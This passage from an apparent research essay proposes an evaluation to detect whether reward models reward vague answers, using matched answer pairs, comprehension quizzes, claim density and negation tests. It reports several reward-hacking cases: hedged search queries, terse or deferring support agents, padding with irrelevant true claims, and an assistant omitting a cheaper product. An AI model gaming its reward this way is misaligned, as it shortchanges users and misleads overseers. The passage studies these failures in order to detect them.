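The first ratings were almost identical, so a company that collected only those would have seen no reason to prefer the more honest assistant.

Delayed feedback still misses whatever the customer never finds out. In one example, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The assistant trained on delayed feedback mentioned only a $950 model, although a $770 model also had them. The customer got adjustable racks and had no way of knowing about the cheaper machine.

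Another approach avoids approval altogether. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) used the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that calculates rewards from a group of the model's own answers to the same question. This reduced sycophancy about as much as training on correct answers did, without needing correct answers or human ratings. It is less clear how well the method would work for open-ended advice, where two good answers may have little in common.

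Delayed ratings would also be harder to use for such advice. If the asker rated the answer about the listening soul a week later, with her report still unwritten, she would probably like it less. But if she had finished the report by then, she might credit the answer, since it contained no clear instructions and she couldn't tell whether she had followed it.

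## How to build an evaluation that detects rewarded vagueness

An evaluation has to measure what people like separately from what they learn, because even delayed approval can't always show whether an answer helped. Researchers have already used most of the necessary parts, including matched rewrites, side-by-side choices, comprehension quizzes and automatic claim counts. The proposal here is to combine them into one test for vagueness and add numerical negation and paraphrase tests, decoy answers and checks late in a conversation.

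### Questions and matched answers

Most of the questions should have answers that a specialist can check, such as "How does a heat pump warm a house in winter?" Before anyone writes an answer, the specialist lists three or four things the asker needs to know. The researchers later write the quiz from this list. Making the list first keeps them from defining a useful answer as whatever the specific answer contains. About a fifth of the questions should have no settled answer, so that "nobody knows yet" is sometimes the best reply. Requests for advice, like the one about procrastination, belong in a separate set, with quiz questions about what to do next.

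A language model then writes an answer and rewrites it twice, as in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues. They first told the model to write an overview that "sounds comprehensive" because it touches on many aspects without giving enough detail about any. They then told it to make the overview concrete by going deeper into the most relevant aspect, at roughly the same length. These instructions produce broad, shallow answers rather than mystical ones, so a test of mystical language needs a separate instruction. Their instruction for adding jargon also needs changing, because it calls for terms that suit technically proficient readers, who might find the result clearer.

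Someone who doesn't know the purpose of the study should then check that the two answers match in length, layout, warmth and confidence. A sensible limit for length is the one Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) used for training pairs in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a difference of at most 10%. A specialist checks that both answers are true. For some questions, the researchers also write a decoy of the same length, full of irrelevant or invented details.

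### Ratings, choices and scores

One group of readers sees a single answer to each question and rates it on the four scales that Tracy and colleagues used, which include how profound and how understandable it is. The four ratings are better kept separate here, since a reader may find an answer both profound and hard to understand. Readers should also give a fifth rating for how useful the answer would be to someone who had asked the question.

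A second group of readers chooses between the two answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues let their raters declare a tie, then dropped the pairs that ended in a tie or a three-way split, which left 91 of the 100 jargon pairs. Counting a tie as half a choice for each answer would keep every pair. Only a random half of the readers should have to explain their choices in writing, to show whether explaining changes what they choose.

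If the vague answers get good ratings when rated alone but lose in side-by-side comparisons, a company that trains on thumbs-up ratings of single answers could reward vagueness.

Reward models score the same answers, and LLM judges compare each pair in both orders. Researchers should record the size of each score difference as well as its direction, because a few large differences can influence training more than many small ones.

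### A quiz on what the answer told the reader

A third group reads one version of each answer and then takes a quiz without looking back. *ReLay* (2026) describes a good way to write the questions. For each medical abstract, GPT-4o drafted ten questions, some testing recall and others deeper understanding, and three medical annotators chose four. All ten could be answered from a plain-language summary alone. If researchers comparing two answers followed that rule and drew the questions from the specific answer, they would settle the result in advance. Drawing them from the specialist's list is fairer, because an overview that mentions three of the points may well beat an answer that explains only one.

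Some questions should make readers apply what they read. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), participants studied how an AI system scored applicants, then answered questions about two new applicants. One question asked which single feature an applicant could change to reach a score of 50. A quiz on each procrastination answer could describe someone with a report due on Friday and ask what she would do tonight if she followed that answer's advice.

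Readers also rate how well they understand the subject. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) separates whether people enjoyed an AI agent from whether its explanations helped them. The timing of the rating matters too, because readers who have already answered factual questions have some idea of how much they can answer, and their rating no longer captures the impression the text made. *Explanation Navigator* and *Translating Legalese* (2023), a study of 120 people who read summaries of court cases, both put the factual questions before the ratings. Asking for a rating right after reading and again after the quiz would capture both the first impression and the later judgment.

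How well people think they understand an answer can differ from how well they score on a quiz about it. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people felt they understood an AI system after reading its explanations, yet predicted its decisions poorly. Another group should take the quiz without reading any answer, to show how much people already knew.

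### Checkpoints and long conversations

A reward model's bias toward vague answers matters most if training passes it on to the language model. Researchers can test this by saving copies of the language model before, during and after approval training and giving each copy the same questions. Liang and colleagues made a simpler before-and-after comparison and calculated its uncertainty by resampling their data 5,000 times. The association between their shopping assistant's internal beliefs and its claims fell from 0.575 to 0.269 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval for the drop of 0.278 to 0.334. Resampling would also work for calculating the uncertainty of a change in vagueness.

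Vagueness could still increase during training for reasons other than the reward model. A stronger test would be to train two copies of the model from the same starting point, one with the original reward model and one with a version corrected to penalize vagueness. If only the first copy became vaguer, the original reward model would be the likely cause.

Researchers also need to read the answers, because the scores may look normal. *CoRe* (2026) describes a model that rewrote search queries for a video service. In a pilot, it learned to add clauses naming several things the user might have meant, because the relevance model behind its reward gave slightly higher scores to queries with the extra keywords. The relevance model processed each query only up to a fixed length, so its scores couldn't reflect how long the queries had become. The training therefore rewarded a form of hedging, though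 in search queries rather than answers.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a way to find flaws that nobody predicted. A language model receives groups of responses from training, each marked as higher- or lower-scored, and lists serious flaws that only the higher-scored ones share. The instructions let the model return an empty list, which should make it less likely to invent a problem.

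The evaluation should also ask questions late in conversations, since Bharadwaj and colleagues tested only single questions. A tester could ask the same question about heat pumps in the first message, after twenty turns about household repairs, and after twenty turns about grief or the nature of consciousness. If the answer gets vaguer after both conversations, the cause is probably their length. If it gets vaguer only after the one about grief or consciousness, the cause is more likely the subject or style. Scoring each late answer with and without the preceding conversation would show whether the reward model also penalizes vagueness less when the conversation is included.

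### Counting claims

Answers from different checkpoints don't come in matched pairs, so researchers also need measures that can score a single text on its own. Readability formulas are a poor choice. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) found that six of eight readability measures, including the widely used Flesch-Kincaid grade level, correlated below 0.3 with people's judgements of plain-language summaries. A vague sentence such as "Delay is the soul's way of listening" would score as easy to read because it has short words and simple grammar.

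A more direct measure is

claim density = 100 × (distinct, relevant, checkable claims) / (words in the answer).

The difficulty is deciding what counts as one claim. *CREDENCE* (2026) sets four requirements for splitting a sentence into claims. Each claim must make at most one checkable assertion, the claims together must cover the sentence, everything the sentence names must appear in at least one claim, and no two claims can be near-paraphrases.

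Counting restated claims only once can change which answer has the higher claim density. In one of Bharadwaj and colleagues' examples, the vague answer says that exercise "helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being". That is four claims in 12 words, or 33 per 100 words. The specific answer says that regular exercise "reduces visceral fat, lowering inflammation and diabetes risk", which is three claims in ten words, or 30 per 100. The vague answer scores higher on a simple count, but its density falls to 17 if "health" and "well-being" count as one claim and "weight" and "body composition" as another.

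A further rule would make the measure less dependent on such decisions. Researchers could replace a claim's subject with a closely related one, and count the original claim only if the new version is no longer obviously true. If the new version is "Sleep supports health", it is as obvious as the original, so the original wouldn't count. If it is "Sleep reduces visceral fat", a reader would have to look it up, so the original would count.

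Language models can split text into claims fairly accurately. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims extracted from 15 responses. They found that one claim misstated the response and that the model had missed three others. But the list of claims can still vary from run to run. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) ran a claim-checking program called VeriScore twice on the same responses and got identical lists for fewer than half of them. An evaluation should therefore average scores over several runs.

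VeriScore also searches the web for evidence. On 300 claims, it agreed with the consensus of two annotators 84% of the time. Where the annotators had initially agreed, it was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A program like this could undercount true but obscure details, which good specific answers often contain.

### Negation and paraphrase as measurements

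The exercise example is thin but clear. Measuring whether a text is unclarifiable in Cohen's sense requires readers. For the negation test, each reader rates how plausible a sentence is from 1 to 7, and later rates the same sentence with a "not" added. Averaging each version over all the readers and comparing the averages would be a mistake. If half the readers firmly believe a clear sentence and half firmly reject it, the two averages will be the same. The difference should come from each reader's own ratings, ignoring its sign:

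negation gap = average |original − negated| − average |original − original rated again|

Subtracting the second term removes the variation that occurs when people rate the same sentence twice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ratings of "You put off tasks when the first step is unclear" change by 3.6 points when someone adds "not" and by 0.8 when readers rate the unchanged sentence again, a gap of 2.8. For the sentence about the listening soul, the changes might be 1.0 and 0.9, a gap of 0.1. The ratings should be days apart, or readers may remember the first and adjust the second to match. A small gap is evidence that a sentence is vague only if readers who know its terms also can't say what the "not" changes.

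In the paraphrase test, five people independently restate a passage without using its main words. Judges who haven't seen the passage then decide whether the two paraphrases in each of the ten possible pairs make the same claim. A score of nine out of ten suggests that the readers found a shared meaning, while one out of ten suggests that they supplied their own. Any two remarks on the same topic will overlap somewhat, so the judges should also compare paraphrases of different answers to the same question to get a baseline match rate.

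"Exercise supports health" would easily pass both tests, because everyone would restate it the same way and reject its denial. An evaluation therefore needs claim density to detect thin text and these two tests to detect obscure text. None of these three measures will detect an answer whose clear sentences fail to support one another, though the quiz might.

Both tests need validation before anyone relies on them. A good start would be to check whether they can separate the random sentences from the motivational quotations in the 2015 studies, and real laws of physics from garbled ones, as sorted by physicists. If the tests can't do this, they won't work on a chatbot's answers.

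### Published measures of empty prose

In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) developed a measure of low-quality AI writing. They asked 19 people in fields such as writing, linguistics and philosophy to define "slop", and grouped the replies into seven features. They put vagueness under "density", the amount of substance relative to length. Three professional copy-editors then marked faults in news articles and in short answers to search queries.

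The editors hardly agreed on which texts were slop. Cohen's kappa for the overall label ranged from −0.12 to 0.11, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They seem to have agreed more on density, which scored 0.55 on Gwet's AC1 but only 0.17 on kappa. The two statistics correct for chance differently, and AC1 can be high when editors mostly agree that a fault is absent, so the density label is promising but not yet dependable.

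Density helped predict which texts the editors called slop, both overall and in news articles. In the search answers, which averaged only 55 words, factual errors and poor structure mattered more. An evaluation validated on news may therefore work less well on short chatbot replies.

Automatic measures did poorly. The best statistical model, which used only features of sentence structure, predicted the slop label with an area under the curve of 0.68. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini labelled 3% to 8% of texts as slop, while people labelled about 35%, and the models found at most 12% of the texts that people had labelled. When the researchers asked GPT-5 about one feature at a time, it marked at least one passage in 80% of news articles, and people did so in 82%. But GPT-5's precision was 0.81, and a program that flagged articles at random would have scored about 0.82, so the result gives little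 support to Shaib and colleagues' view that GPT-5 and people broadly agree about which articles have problems.

In *The BS-meter*, Trevisan, Giddens and colleagues (2024) collected 1,000 articles from *Nature*, had ChatGPT write imitations with the same titles, and trained two classifiers to tell them apart, one using word frequencies and the other using context. Both classifiers separated the two kinds of article perfectly. Their combined score runs from 0 (like *Nature*) to 100 (like ChatGPT).

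The researchers then scored British party manifestos, which averaged 49.4, and everyday speech, which averaged 9.4. Texts from what the anthropologist David Graeber called "bullshit jobs", such as corporate mission statements, averaged 52.5, compared with 28.9 for texts such as repair instructions. Trevisan and colleagues conclude that their meter detects a kind of language used by chatbots, politicians and people in pointless jobs.

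These differences are large, but the meter measures resemblance to ChatGPT's prose rather than emptiness. A score near 50 means the manifestos were about as similar to Nature as to ChatGPT, and casual speech may score low because chatbots don't talk that way. The meter is also unsuitable for matched pairs, since the same model writes both answers. A developer who trained a model to score lower might get empty prose in the style of Nature.

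### A worked example with 200 pairs

Suppose researchers test 200 matched pairs, with five readers choosing between the answers in each. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Reward model scores the vague answer higher | Reward model scores the specific answer higher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people choose the vague answer | 46 | 14 | 60 |
| Most people choose the specific answer | 74 | 66 | 140 |
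| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

People choose the vague answer in 30% of pairs and the reward model in 60%, a gap of 30 percentage points. Only the 88 pairs on which they disagree contribute to the gap, so its standard error is

√(74 + 14 − (74 − 14)² / 200) / 200 ≈ 0.042, or 4.2 points.

The 95% interval is about 22 to 38 points, so chance in the selection of questions is very unlikely to explain the gap. The reward model's 60% has an interval of 53% to 67%, which excludes 50%, so the model favours vague answers rather than just penalising them less than people do.

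The quiz shows whether the vague answers deserved to win:

| | No answer | Vague answer | Specific answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz score | 38% | 44% | 67% |
| Felt understanding after reading (1 to 7) | – | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Felt understanding after the quiz (1 to 7) | 2.6 | 4.1 | 5.0 |

Readers of the vague answers scored 6 points higher than people who had read nothing, while readers of the specific answers scored 29 points higher. Both groups of readers felt almost equally well informed until they took the quiz. If the difference between the two answers varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 28 points, the 95% interval for the 23-point average difference is about 19 to 27 points.

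The reward model might still have rated the vague answer higher mainly where an overview was more helpful. To check, the researchers look only at the 120 pairs in which it rated the vague answer higher. If readers in those pairs scored 45% with the vague answer and 66% with the specific one, the vague answers were less helpful even there, and the reward model is rewarding vagueness.

Other results would mean something different:

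| People choose vague | Reward model chooses vague | Quiz: vague, specific | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 44%, 67% | The reward model rewards vagueness, but people don't |
| 62% | 64% | 44%, 67% | Both reward it |
| 30% | 48% | 44%, 67% | The reward model tolerates vagueness without rewarding it |
| 30% | 31% | 44%, 67% | Neither rewards it |
| 62% | 64% | 68%, 66% | The overviews were just as useful, so this isn't rewarded vagueness |

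When both people and the reward model choose the less useful answer, making the reward model agree more closely with people won't help. The developer would have to train on something else, such as quiz results. When the reward model merely tolerates vagueness, training puts little pressure on the model to become vaguer, even though the 18-point gap may look alarming. It also puts little pressure on an already vague model to become clearer.

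### False alarms and gaming

Giving both answers in a pair the same length prevents one obvious false alarm, but measuring claim density creates another. An answer that includes a forty-word example for a beginner will have a lower density than a bare list of facts, even though it may teach the beginner more. Low density is therefore more useful as a warning sign of vagueness than high density is as a target.

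Honest uncertainty can look like evasion. If a question has no settled answer, "The trials were small and disagree" should earn full marks, and the quiz should include a question about how confident the evidence allows a reader to be. A hedge that specifies what is unknown, or why, can count as a claim, while "results may vary" usually shouldn't. The opposite mistake is to reward caution for its own sake. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes customer-support agents whose reward depended only on how well the evidence supported their claims. They could score well by replying briefly, leaving parts of a request unanswered or passing the customer to a human operator. A reward for covering more of the needed points made their answers more substantial but also increased unsupported claims.

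*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the same trade-off. Its models learned to avoid errors by giving short, uninformative answers. Rewarding answers that an LLM judge found more informative than the original model's barely increased the number of claims. Basing the reward on a direct comparison of how many claims the two answers made increased it more, but also raised the risk of false claims.

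Poems, prayers and words of comfort should be in the evaluation only as controls. If they score poorly when a user has asked for them, the evaluation is measuring style regardless of what the user wanted.

Jargon can also be the right choice for some readers. *Know Your Audience* (2024) compared summaries at three levels of complexity. Readers who knew least about a topic found the simplest version much easier to read than the most complex one (a difference of 1.65). For the two most knowledgeable groups, the difference was less than 0.1 in either direction. An average over all readers would hide this, so researchers should recruit both experts and outsiders and report their results separately. If a technical answer improves the experts' quiz scores, its terms are useful to them.

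Judges may share the bias they are supposed to detect. If one model writes the answers, labels them as vague and picks the winner, its idea of vagueness will go unchallenged. Different models should do these jobs, and people should check a sample of each one's work. A multiple-choice quiz with a specialist's answer key also helps guard against this bias because no language model has to grade it.

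Irrelevant detail may be the hardest problem to prevent. Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with a reward for accurate claims and for the number of them. Supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 38.3, and the share of claims with support rose from 45.0% to 74.5%. But GPT-4o preferred the new answers to the original model's only 36.9% of the time, because the trained model had added true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes was. Its answer described him as an immigration attorney, noted that details of his work weren't readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

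Chen and colleagues largely solved this by rewarding answers that a judge preferred to the original model's, instead of rewarding the number of claims. The win rate rose to 54.4%, with 29.0 supported claims per answer. But irrelevant claims are common even without a reward for detail. Amatya and colleagues retrained five published methods, including Chen and colleagues', on a smaller scale. Every method that gave long answers produced true but irrelevant claims in at least 36% of its biographies, and Chen and colleagues' was no worse than the others. Filtering out such claims automatically is risky, since the filter was correct for 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed.

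The decoys test for this. A decoy about heat pumps might give the year of the first patent and an invented efficiency figure to two decimal places, without explaining that the pump moves heat from the cold air outside. If a reward model or judge scores the decoy above an honest but vague overview, penalising vagueness alone will teach a model to make things up.
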